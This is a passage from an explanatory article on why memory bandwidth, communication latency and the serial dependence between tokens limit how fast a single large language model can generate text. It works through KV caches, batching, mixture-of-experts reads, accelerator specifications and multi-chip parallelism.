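# Memory bandwidth and latency limits on how fast a single large model can think

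## How a language model produces text, and what "speed" means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, which produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out whole tasks on their own all run on such models. A model produces its output one small piece at a time, and each piece requires a complete calculation through the model.

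Can one large model think hundreds of times faster than a person, and what would stop it? The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could kill everyone, expect it to think far faster than people. Such claims range from thousands to a million times human speed.

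For today's models "thinking" has a fairly concrete meaning. A reasoning model writes out a long run of intermediate text before it gives its answer, which Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare to people solving a problem step by step. So the speed at which such a model thinks is roughly the speed at which it writes. (Only roughly, because a lot of calculation happens inside the model for each piece of text and never shows up as words.)

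### One token's way through the model

The pieces of text, called tokens, can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters or three quarters of a word per token. The ratio varies with the model and the language. Reasoning tokens also count as output, even when the user never sees them.

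Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model from July 2026, is a convenient example because most leading companies keep even the size of their models secret. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens.

Suppose someone sends this model a question of 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens. The software looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, here a row of 7,168 numbers. The vectors then go through the layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward network works on each token's vector by itself. Both parts add their results to the vector, which then moves on to the next layer.

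Attention needs a closer look, because it creates the data that the model has to carry along from token to token. The layer multiplies a token's vector by matrices of weights and gets three kinds of shorter vector: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the query of the current token $n$ with the keys of all tokens up to that point, and takes an average of their values, weighted by how well query and key match:

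$$\text{output}_n = \sum_{i \le n} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q_n \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le n} \exp(q_n \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key vector. (Kimi K3 does this in only 24 of its layers. The other 69 use a cheaper variant that keeps a running summary of fixed size in place of the individual keys and values.)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector of the last token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program draws one token according to those probabilities. This computation, from the lookup table to the probabilities, is called a forward pass. The program appends the new token to the text and runs another forward pass, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end.

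The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, because each token draws only on what came before it. Computing them again on every pass would be a waste, so the software stores them. This store is the KV cache (for "key-value"), and every step of writing, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes it, consists of a full forward pass that also attends over the whole cache. For ordinary attention its size in bytes is

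$$2 \times L \times h \times d \times n \times b$$

where the 2 stands for keys and values, $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of separate sets of keys and values that each layer keeps, $n$ the number of tokens so far and $b$ the bytes per number. For Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh get 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000, or roughly a third of a megabyte for every token of text. Newer designs need much less. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists 27 kilobytes per token for a derivative of Kimi K3 with the same architecture.

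### Prefill, decode and the order of the steps

The 1,000 tokens of the question all exist before the model starts, so the hardware can push them through layer 1 together, then through layer 2 together, and so on up to layer 93. This phase, called prefill, fills the KV cache and yields the first token of the answer. Meta (2025) reported that its Llama 3 405B, spread over 16 servers, processed a prompt of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, in 3.8 seconds, or about 34,000 tokens per second. A prompt of a million tokens took 77 seconds, or about 13,000 tokens per second. The rate drops partly because every token attends to all earlier ones, so the work of attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

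Writing the answer is a different phase, decode, and nothing like those rates is available there. A language model assigns a probability to a text $y_1, \dots, y_T$ that follows a prompt $X$ one factor at a time, in the notation of *PrefillShare* (2026):

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens written before $y_t$. Each factor depends on tokens that the program has already drawn. If a proof so far reads "Suppose that n is", the next token could be "even" or "odd", and the pass after that takes the chosen word as its input. Until the draw has happened, that input doesn't exist. For a single text, *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) concludes, there is "no possibility of parallelism" from one token to the next.

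Even with a lot of spare hardware, computing the next pass for every candidate token in advance is impractical, because 160,000 candidates produce 160,000 branches after one step and more than 25 billion after two. Speculative decoding, which guesses only the likely continuations and checks them together, does work within limits. Most other improvements leave the dependency between successive tokens in place. For example, sharing keys and values inside a layer reduces the data each step has to move, but *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) notes that the dependency remains.

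Inside each pass there is another chain. Layer $k+1$ takes as its input the vector that layer $k$ puts out:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + f_k(x_k)$$

with $f_k$ standing for everything that layer $k$ computes. If the layers only multiplied by matrices, someone could multiply all 93 matrices together once, beforehand, and replace the whole stack with a single step. But the weighting in attention and the functions inside the feed-forward networks are nonlinear, and this rules the shortcut out. The layers have to run in order, during prefill as much as during decode. What prefill gains is that one trip through the stack serves the whole prompt, while in decode one trip ordinarily yields one token.

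An answer of 1,000 tokens from Kimi K3 thus takes 93,000 layer calculations, one after another. Other large models have a similar number of layers. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 61. A model can also use the same layer more than once per token. GLM-5.4, from November 2026, has 78 distinct layers but, according to Raschka, runs 28 of them twice, which makes 106 steps per token, and this is the count that matters for speed.

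### Weights, bytes and experts

The amount of data in a pass depends on the number of weights and the precision of each one. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits, and half a byte at 4 bits. *LLM inference speed of light* calculates that the small model Mistral 7B uses about 7.1 billion weights in its matrix calculations, so the hardware must read 14.2 gigabytes per token at 16 bits or 7.1 gigabytes at 8 bits. Lower precision makes each weight a coarser approximation, but developers accept this because, with care, it does little harm to output quality.

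Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to run with 4-bit weights. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual size is somewhat higher because the attention weights and several other parts stay at a higher precision (SemiAnalysis, *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*).

Each token uses only part of that. Kimi K3, like most of the largest open models now, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called "experts", instead of a single big one, and a small routing calculation picks a few of them for each token. In nearly every layer, Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts, and every token also goes through two more. Each token uses 104 billion weights, or 3.7% of the total. Across the 75 models in Raschka's table in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, the share ranges from 2.9% to 20.8%.

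A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two relevant sizes, its total weights and its active weights. The hardware must hold all 2.8 trillion weights ready, since the next token may need any of the experts. But to produce one token in one stream, it only has to fetch the 104 billion active weights, which take up at least 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

### The parts of an accelerator

Data centres run these models on accelerators, chips that specialise in multiplying matrices. Graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA are the most common kind, and Google has its own, the Tensor Processing Unit. Four parts of such a chip matter for speed.

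The arithmetic units do the multiplying and adding. According to NVIDIA's specification, those in its 2026 Rubin GPU perform 17,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. SRAM, a very fast memory that takes up a lot of space per byte, sits beside them on the same piece of silicon. Ordinary processors have tens of megabytes of SRAM, and Kimi K3 needs about a thousand times that, 52 gigabytes, for one token.

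The weights are instead stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor. Rubin has eight stacks, which together hold 288 gigabytes, and the processor can read from them at 19.2 terabytes per second. During a forward pass, each layer's weights move from HBM through the SRAM to the arithmetic units. By the time the processor needs the same weights for the next token, other weights have replaced them in the SRAM, so it must read them from HBM again.

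Finally, chips are linked to each other. Rubin's links run at 3 terabytes per second, less than a sixth of the rate of its own memory. A model like Kimi K3 needs these links because its 1.4 terabytes of weights take up at least five Rubin GPUs, before counting the KV cache, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. The chips work on the same token together and exchange partial results many times per pass. In *How to Scale Your Model*, Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025) treat arithmetic, memory and communication as the three things that can limit a model's speed, and warn that adding chips usually shortens the calculation but lengthens the communication.

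### Serial speed and throughput

People use "tokens per second" for two quantities that can differ by a factor of a thousand. Serial speed is the rate at which a model generates tokens in a single stream, such as one user's response or one line of thought. Throughput is the total rate across all the streams a system serves at once. A system that runs a thousand streams at 50 tokens per second each has a throughput of 50,000 tokens per second, but its serial speed is still 50 tokens per second.

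Such a system takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, to generate a chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long. The other 999 streams can be used for other problems or other attempts at the same problem during that time, but they can't generate the second half of the chain before the first half exists.

Systems serve many streams together because it is cheap. The hardware can fetch a layer's weights once and use them for every stream in the batch. Finn, in *Inference Arithmetic*, calculates an example with 64 users in which each decode step takes 12.75 milliseconds. Every user then gets about 78 tokens per second, while the total comes to 4,255 after allowing for the time that goes into reading prompts. (These are ceilings. Finn puts the throughput of real systems at 20 to 50% of the theoretical peak.)

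Past a point, increasing total throughput slows each stream. Each stream has its own KV cache, which the hardware has to read in addition to the shared weights, so a bigger batch makes every step longer. Schreiber writes in *Inference Performance from First Principles* that batching "trades per-request latency for throughput". A company that wants fast streams runs small batches and pays more per token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this tradeoff between serial speed and cost.

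NVIDIA advertises up to 35 times higher throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models when its Rubin racks work together with a second kind of chip. This figure measures how many tokens the system produces from a given amount of electricity. A buyer could use the whole gain to run more streams at the old speed, so the figure doesn't show that any single stream gets faster.

There is also a delay before a stream starts, called the time to first token, which covers prefill. With a reasoning model, the wait for the first *visible* word is longer because the model first writes its intermediate text at decode speed.

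Any comparison with human thought has to start from serial speed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares frontier models and lists Kimi K3's speed as about 33 tokens per second. If each pass yields one token, a pass takes 30 milliseconds at that rate, and each of the 93 layers takes about a third of a millisecond. To write a hundred times faster, still at one token per pass, the system would have to finish each layer in a little over three microseconds, including fetching that layer's weights and exchanging results between the chips.

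## Why reading memory, and not arithmetic, sets the pace

Fetching a model's weights usually takes far longer than calculating with them. The simplest case is a model that fits on a single chip and has generated so little text that its KV cache is negligible.

For each forward pass the chip has to read all the weights from HBM, and it has to calculate with them. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ operations per token, or $2Nb$ for a batch of $b$ streams. The chip can read the next weights while it calculates with the current ones, so the slower of the two jobs sets the time. Erdil writes the time per token as

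$$t = \max\left(\frac{p\,N}{B},\ \frac{2\,N\,b}{C}\right)$$

where $p$ is the number of bytes per weight, $B$ the memory bandwidth and $C$ the arithmetic rate.

Take a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, running a single stream on an H100, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU of 2022. The H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes per second and performs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

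$$\frac{70 \times 10^9}{3.3 \times 10^{12}} \approx 21 \text{ ms to read}, \qquad \frac{2 \times 70 \times 10^9}{2 \times 10^{15}} = 0.07 \text{ ms to calculate}$$

Reading memory takes 300 times as long as the arithmetic. The chip can generate at most 47 tokens per second, and at that rate its arithmetic units are busy about a third of a percent of the time. Making the arithmetic ten times faster would not raise that limit, but using 4-bit weights could double it, because the chip would have half as many bytes to read.

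The same is true of chips other than the H100. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) modelled decode on a range of current and hypothetical chips, some with about 30 times the bandwidth of today's HBM. At small batch sizes, the arithmetic units were never more than 1% busy.

### Arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it reads. A single stream at 8 bits per weight has an intensity of 2, because each one-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. An H100 could do about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

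The roofline model turns this into a formula. If a calculation has intensity $I$, the chip can perform at most

$$\min(C,\ B \cdot I)$$

operations per second. The graph slopes upwards while memory is the limit and goes flat where arithmetic takes over, hence the name. The corner lies at $I = C/B$, about 600 operations per byte for the H100. Single-stream decode, at 2, is very far down the slope.

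A chip can raise the intensity by using each weight for several tokens before it drops it. Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix of $D \times F$ weights by the vectors of $b$ tokens. This takes $2bDF$ operations, and the chip has to move the matrix, the input vectors and the output vectors:

$$I = \frac{2bDF}{p\,(bD + DF + bF)} \approx \frac{2b}{p}$$

The approximation holds because $D$ and $F$ are in the thousands, so the matrix is much larger than the vectors. The intensity therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed together.

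This is why prefill is so much faster than decode. A prompt of 1,000 tokens already has an intensity of about 2,000 at 8 bits, so arithmetic becomes the limit. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates the time each phase takes for a 70-billion-weight Llama model on two H100s. Reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes at least 37 milliseconds, while writing an answer of the same length takes at least 13 seconds with 64 users sharing the system.

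### The critical batch size

In decode, the tokens that go through together have to come from different streams. The batch size at which reading and calculating take equally long follows from setting the two terms of the speed formula equal:

$$\frac{p\,N}{B} = \frac{2\,N\,b^*}{C} \quad\Rightarrow\quad b^* = \frac{p\,C}{2B}$$

For the H100 at 8 bits, this critical batch size is about 300. It is the same for small and large dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) because the number of weights cancels out. It is also the same at 16 bits, because each weight takes twice as many bytes and the H100 calculates half as fast.

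With up to 300 streams, the 70-billion-weight model still takes 21 milliseconds per step, so each stream gets 47 tokens per second and total throughput rises from 47 to about 14,000 tokens per second. Beyond 300, each additional stream makes the step longer and the cost per token stops falling. Erdil concludes that, in this simple case, a provider with enough customers should always run at the critical batch size, because smaller batches cost more per token and don't make any stream faster.

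Real systems depart from this quickly, because each stream also needs memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and the weights take up 70. The KV cache for Llama 3 70B takes a third of a megabyte per token, so the remaining 10 gigabytes can hold about 30,000 tokens, or only 100 for each of 300 streams.

### What batching can't share

If the chip has to reread $K$ bytes of KV cache for each stream, and memory remains the limit, a step takes

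$$t = \frac{p\,N + b\,K}{B}$$

The chip therefore reads $pN/b + K$ bytes for each token written. A bigger batch shrinks the first term, but $K$ stays the same because every stream has a different text.

$K$ gets very large at long context. For Llama 3 405B, Davies and colleagues calculate 15.75 gigabytes for one user with a context of 64,000 tokens, assuming one byte per stored number. With 32 such users, the caches take up 504 gigabytes, more than the weights.

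Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights from the French company Mistral, stores about 360 kilobytes per token of text. By Erdil's calculation it has to reread 36 gigabytes of KV cache for every new token at a context of 100,000 tokens. The weights take up 244 gigabytes at 16 bits, so from eight streams upwards the caches account for most of the reading. A batch of 100 streams has to read about 3,800 gigabytes per step against 280 for a single stream, which makes each step almost 14 times as long. (With short texts, by the simple formula, 100 streams would have cost no additional time at all.)

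Bigger batches don't raise the arithmetic intensity of attention either. In the original design, each layer has many attention "heads" that work side by side, and each head has its own queries, keys and values. The chip reads a stored key, compares it with one query and is done with it. If $g$ heads share the same keys and values, it can use what it has read $g$ times, and Erdil derives an intensity of

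$$I_{\text{attention}} = \frac{2g}{p}$$

With no sharing and 16-bit numbers, this is one operation per byte, while the H100 could do about 300 at that precision. Its arithmetic units would be less than 1% busy no matter how many streams the system served.

Sharing keys and values between attention heads also makes the cache smaller. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had no sharing. Patel and Singh calculate that it would need 618 gigabytes of KV cache for a context of 128,000 tokens, compared with 350 gigabytes for its weights, though it never accepted texts that long. Llama 3 70B uses grouped-query attention, with 64 heads sharing 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. In Patel and Singh's table, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which uses sharing, needs a smaller cache at 128,000 tokens (43 gigabytes) than the 7-billion-weight version,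 which doesn't (69 gigabytes).

In the extreme case all heads share a single set, which costs some quality. The Chinese company DeepSeek found a different way to compress the cache, called multi-head latent attention. For each token, a layer stores one short vector $c$, from which a matrix $U$ could reconstruct the key of any head. The reconstruction never has to happen, because

$$q \cdot (U c) = (U^{\top} q) \cdot c$$

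and the software can merge $U^{\top}$ into the matrix that produces the query. The same trick works for the values. In DeepSeek V3, a layer stores 576 numbers per token where 128 separate heads would need 32,768. In exchange, each comparison runs over 512 numbers, up from 128, so the arithmetic of attention grows by a factor of four.

That exchange can make arithmetic the bottleneck again. Davies and colleagues find that at long context and with many streams, the intensity of DeepSeek V3 approaches 512 operations per byte, close to the 600 that an H100 can perform, while Llama 3 405B approaches 32. Erdil expects models with this kind of attention often to hit the arithmetic limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. But this applies to large batches. With one stream and a context of 128,000 tokens, Davies and colleagues get an intensity of less than 5 for both models, because the weights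 still make up most of the data read.

The KV cache is becoming less of a problem with newer designs when a model follows a single line of thought. The derivative of Kimi K3 needs 27 kilobytes of cache per token, so a context of 100,000 tokens adds 2.7 gigabytes to the 52 or more that the chips have to read anyway.

### How many experts a batch wakes up

For mixture-of-experts models, batching shares the weights less well. Two streams can share an expert's weights only if the router happens to send both of them to that expert. Suppose it picks one in every $s$ experts for each token, independently and with equal probability. Then a given expert stays unused by all $b$ streams with probability $(1 - 1/s)^b$, and Erdil gets

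$$N_{\text{read}} = N_{\text{shared}} + \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right)^b\right) N_{\text{experts}}$$

where $N_{\text{shared}}$ stands for the weights that every token uses, such as those in attention. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts, so $s$ is 56. Its 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active weights imply that about 55 billion weights are shared and the rest belong to the experts that the router chooses from. With all weights at 4 bits, the formula gives:

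| Batch size | Share of experts in use | Read per step | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 52 GB | 52 GB |
| 10 | 16% | 254 GB | 25 GB |
| 100 | 84% | 1,170 GB | 12 GB |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 1,400 GB | 1.4 GB |

A dense model can serve a hundred short streams in the same time per step as one. For Kimi K3, going from one stream to a hundred increases the amount to read 23-fold, so a provider who batches streams to make tokens cheap slows every stream down a lot. The critical batch size, the batch needed to keep the arithmetic units busy, also rises 27-fold, from about 300 to about 8,000. This is because each token uses only 104 billion weights, while a large batch has to read all 2.8 trillion.

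The formula is only an approximation. Routers don't pick experts evenly, and when streams favour the same experts the chips have less to read.

Published speed limits also depend heavily on how many experts the chips are assumed to read per token. Davies and colleagues assume that the chips read all of them, even with a single stream. On eight chips, they get 52 tokens per second for DeepSeek V3 and 86 for Llama 3 405B. Erdil's formula counts only the experts used, which would reverse the order because DeepSeek V3 uses only 8 of its 256 experts per token. Erdil's assumption seems better for single streams, because the chips can wait for the router's output before reading any experts.

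### Bandwidth and arithmetic on current chips

The table below gives peak figures, mostly from Patel and Singh, for recent chips. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The final column shows the most tokens per second a single stream could get from a model with 70 gigabytes of weights.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Trillion operations per second | Critical batch size | Ceiling for one stream |
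|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 2.0 | 312 (16-bit) | 156 | 29 |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 3.35 | 990 (16-bit) | 296 | 48 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 4.8 | 990 (16-bit) | 206 | 69 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 8.0 | 2,250 (16-bit) | 281 | 114 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 7.37 | 2,307 (16-bit) | 313 | 105 |
| Amazon Trainium3 (2025) | 4.9 | 2,520 (8-bit) | 257 | 70 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 19.2 | 17,500 (8-bit) | 456 | 274 |

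Overall, arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. From the H100 to Rubin, the rate of 8-bit arithmetic rose almost ninefold, while bandwidth rose less than sixfold. The H200 was an exception, because NVIDIA raised only its bandwidth, which directly speeds up decoding.

Rubin widened the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth again. At launch, NVIDIA advertised the chip as having five times its predecessor's arithmetic rate on 4-bit numbers and 2.8 times its bandwidth, at 22 terabytes per second, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. NVIDIA later lowered the bandwidth to 19.2 terabytes per second without an announcement and left the arithmetic figure unchanged, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). The new figure is 2.4 times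 the B200's bandwidth. In the 70-gigabyte example, the change lowers the ceiling for a single stream from 314 tokens per second to 274, and the fivefold gain in arithmetic does not raise it.

Memory lags behind partly because reading it takes so much energy. Patel and Singh cite estimates of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for reading 64 bits from memory outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. The estimates are for an older manufacturing process, but the gap hasn't closed since. Designs that keep the weights in SRAM avoid much of this energy use, but each chip holds very little data. High-bandwidth memory has also been scarce since 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

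If a single Rubin GPU could hold all of Kimi K3, it would read the 52 gigabytes needed for one token in 2.7 milliseconds, which would limit it to about 370 tokens per second. The listed speed of about 33 tokens per second is less than a tenth of that. Large batches probably explain much of the gap, but real chips also fall short of their limits when running only one stream.

### How close real chips come

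Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured how far short they fall. The study ran one stream at a time through three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, on four NVIDIA GPUs and at four context lengths. For each combination Chen compared the median time of 30 decode steps with the theoretical minimum, the bytes of weights and KV cache divided by the chip's peak bandwidth. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, with 16-bit weights and a context of about 2,000 tokens:

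| GPU | Peak bandwidth (TB/s) | Theoretical minimum | Measured | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 0.3 | 51.2 ms | 63.2 ms | 81% |
| L40S | 0.86 | 17.8 ms | 24.6 ms | 72% |
| A100 | 2.0 | 7.5 ms | 24.2 ms | 31% |
| H100 | 3.35 | 4.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4, a cheap and fairly slow GPU, but generated text less than four times as fast. The A100 has more than twice the bandwidth of the L40S but was no faster.

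Chen attributes the shortfall to launch overhead. A GPU runs a forward pass as a series of small programs called kernels, around 280 per token for this model. The server's CPU has to start each one, which takes about the same time whichever GPU is used. Each kernel runs long enough on the L4 to hide this delay, but the H100 finishes kernels so quickly that it has to wait for the next one.

To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the whole series once and replays it in one go. Chen decided beforehand to reject the explanation if the H100's speedup was below 1.15 times or the L4's was above it. Over ten fresh runs, the H100 sped up 1.26 times, from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds per token, and the L4 sped up only 1.03 times.

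Launch overhead slows the H100, but Chen overstates its effect by calling it the binding constraint. It accounts for 3 of the 10 milliseconds by which those ten runs exceeded the minimum, and the other 7 remain after CUDA Graphs has removed it. Davies and colleagues found a similar gap when they timed an H100 on a single multiplication of a large matrix by a vector. Their model predicted 146 microseconds, and the chip took 736. They attribute the gap to launch delays and poor prefetching, meaning that the chip often requested data too late and had to wait for it. Erdil estimates that a kernel launch takes about 4 microseconds, so waiting for data probably matters much more for a single multiplication.

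Reading fewer bytes doesn't automatically save time either. On the L4, 4-bit weights should have cut the time per token to roughly a quarter of the original 62 milliseconds. Chen got 59 milliseconds with one common software package, 45 with another and 17 with a third, whose kernels suit that chip. Longer contexts also add more time than the extra bytes alone would explain. For Mistral 7B on the L4, going from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens of context added 6 milliseconds to the theoretical minimum and 90 to the measured time.

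These are small models on rented cloud machines, running on general-purpose software. Production systems already use CUDA Graphs, and a larger model gives each kernel more work, so the fixed delays should matter less. But production systems don't reach the ceiling either, as the range of 20 to 50% in Finn's comparison shows.

People often call decode "memory-bound", which is right insofar as arithmetic isn't the obstacle. Even in Chen's fastest H100 runs, the calculations for one token would keep the arithmetic units busy for only about 0.015 of the 11.8 milliseconds. But on fast chips, doubling the bandwidth doesn't double the speed. If the bandwidth of that H100 doubled and all other delays stayed the same, the time per token would fall from 11.8 to 9.5 milliseconds, an increase in speed of about a quarter. The bandwidth formula gives an upper limit on speed, and the faster the memory gets,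 the more the actual speed depends on everything else that happens during a pass. Splitting a large model over many chips has the same effect, because each chip has only a small share of the weights to read. With Kimi K3's 52 gigabytes spread evenly over 64 Rubin GPUs, the reading would take 0.04 milliseconds per token.

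## Why adding more chips stops helping

If reading from memory were the only limit, Kimi K3 could generate about 24,000 tokens per second on 64 Rubin GPUs, but its listed speed is 33 tokens per second. Adding chips can't close that gap completely, because chips that share a model have to exchange results many times per token, and each exchange takes a few microseconds however little data it carries.

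### Dividing a model between chips

The simplest way to divide a model is between layers, which engineers call pipeline parallelism. Suppose four H100s share the 70-billion-weight model from the last section, at 8 bits per weight. The first GPU gets layers 1 to 20, the second layers 21 to 40, and so on. Each has 17.5 gigabytes to read, which takes 5.3 milliseconds. But the second GPU can't start on a token until the first has finished, because its input doesn't exist yet. A token therefore still takes 21 milliseconds, the same as on a single chip. (Reading ahead doesn't help much either, since the SRAM on an H100 has room for only about 50 megabytes of weights.)

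Other streams can fill the idle time. With four groups of streams, each GPU always has one group to work on, and the system writes four times as many tokens in total, but each stream still runs at 47 per second. The chip designer Reiner Pope said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 that pipelining is "neither better nor worse for latency". It does mean that each chip has to store only a quarter of the weights. The KV cache per chip doesn't shrink, because four stages need four groups of streams to stay busy, and each stream has its own cache. Erdil concludes that a provider whose chips have enough memory may as well run separate copies of the model, which don't have to communicate.

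To speed up a single stream, the chips have to work on the same layer at the same time. Tensor parallelism does this by cutting up the matrices. The feed-forward part of a layer multiplies a token's vector $x$ by a matrix $A$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix $B$. Each chip $i$ gets some of the rows of $A$ and the matching columns of $B$, so that

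$$y = B\,\sigma(A x) = \sum_i B_i\,\sigma(A_i x)$$

Every chip starts with the whole of $x$ and can do both multiplications without contacting the others, because $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. Each chip ends up with a full-length vector that is its share of a sum. The next step is nonlinear in the total, so the chips must add up their shares before continuing, in an exchange called an all-reduce. Attention works in much the same way, with each chip taking some of the heads, and also ends in an all-reduce. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) describes these two all-reduces per layer, which come to 160 per token for the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B.

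In the classic form of all-reduce, the chips form a ring. With four chips, each one cuts its vector into quarters. Every chip passes one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After three hops, each chip holds the finished total for a different quarter. The finished quarters then travel around the ring for three more hops, until every chip has all four. With $R$ chips, this takes $2(R-1)$ hops.

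The time for one all-reduce among $P$ chips has a fixed part and a part that depends on the amount of data. *KernelSight-LM* fits measurements on NVIDIA hardware with

$$t = \alpha + \frac{2(P-1)}{P} \cdot \frac{S}{\beta}$$

where $S$ is the size of the vector in bytes, $\beta$ the bandwidth of the links, and $\alpha$ a start-up time that grows slowly with the number of chips. In Llama 3 70B the vector of one token has 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes at 16 bits. Eight H100s, whose links carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, need 0.06 microseconds for the second term, while $\alpha$ is several microseconds. Faster links in the usual sense, with more bytes per second, therefore do almost nothing for a single stream.

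Most of $\alpha$ is synchronization time. A chip must wait to read its neighbour's numbers until they are complete, and wait to overwrite its own until other chips have read them. According to *SiFAR* (2026), this synchronization takes up most of the time of a small all-reduce. Systems with large batches can hide some of the delay by calculating for some streams while they exchange results for others, but with only one or a few streams there isn't enough calculation to do this.

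*Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compares dividing a model by layers with tensor parallelism on two small linked machines. Over an ordinary network connection, an all-reduce of 8 kilobytes took 143 microseconds. Tensor parallelism needs 64 of them per token for Llama 3.1 8B, or about 9.1 milliseconds in all, and dividing the model by layers was faster. With a connection that lets each machine write directly into the other's memory, the all-reduce took 27 microseconds and the total fell to 1.7 milliseconds. Tensor parallelism was then faster, because both GPUs could read their weights at the same time. The estimated saving of 7.4 milliseconds per token is close to the measured saving of 7 to 11 milliseconds, which depended on the precision of the weights.

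### Steinhardt's case for spreading out

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, asked how quickly a forward pass could run if GPUs were plentiful. The analysis treats a pass as a chain of matrix multiplications. It cuts every matrix into square blocks of $m \times m$ weights and gives each GPU one block. For a batch of $b$ tokens at 16 bits, a GPU then has to exchange $4mb$ bytes with the others, move $4mb + 2m^2$ bytes to and from its memory, and perform $2m^2b$ operations. The slowest of these sets the time for one multiplication:

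$$t = \max\left(\frac{4mb}{B_{\text{net}}},\ \frac{4mb + 2m^2}{B},\ \frac{2m^2 b}{C}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{net}}$ is the network bandwidth, $B$ the memory bandwidth and $C$ the arithmetic rate. The width of the model has dropped out, since a wider matrix only means more blocks and more GPUs.

Smaller blocks give each GPU less to do, but below a certain size its arithmetic units start to wait for memory. With $m = b$, the second and third terms are equal at $m = 3C/B$, which gives a time of $54C^2/B^3$. For A100 GPUs, the blocks are then about 470 weights wide and a multiplication takes 0.7 microseconds, or 1.2 if the network is the bottleneck. Real arithmetic units are busy perhaps 30 to 50% of the time, and Steinhardt put the delay per multiplication at about 1.5 microseconds. Together these raise the estimate to 4 or 5 microseconds. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-weight model from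 2022, has about 160 multiplications in a row, so a pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds, or 1,400 tokens per second.

This estimate assumes the hardware stays reasonably busy. Passes can be much faster if someone is willing to waste capacity. Suppose the block width $m$ and the batch size $b$ both shrink by a factor of $k$. The work per GPU, $2m^2b$, falls by a factor of $k^3$. Each GPU spends most of its time on memory and is only $1/k$ as busy, so the time falls by a factor of $k^2$. With $k = 10$, a hundred times as many GPUs would run at a tenth of their former utilization and finish each pass in a hundredth of the time.

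Steinhardt mentioned that latency would eventually stop the speedup from adding chips, at a few microseconds per layer, but left it out of the $k^2$ rule. Steinhardt's figures imply that this limit is close. A delay of 1.5 microseconds at each of 160 multiplications adds up to 0.24 milliseconds, so no choice of $k$ could make the 0.7-millisecond pass three times faster.

### Erdil's reply: a best number of chips

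If this argument is right, Erdil asked in 2025, "why are LLMs typically not served at much faster speeds?" Erdil answered with a formula that includes the delays.

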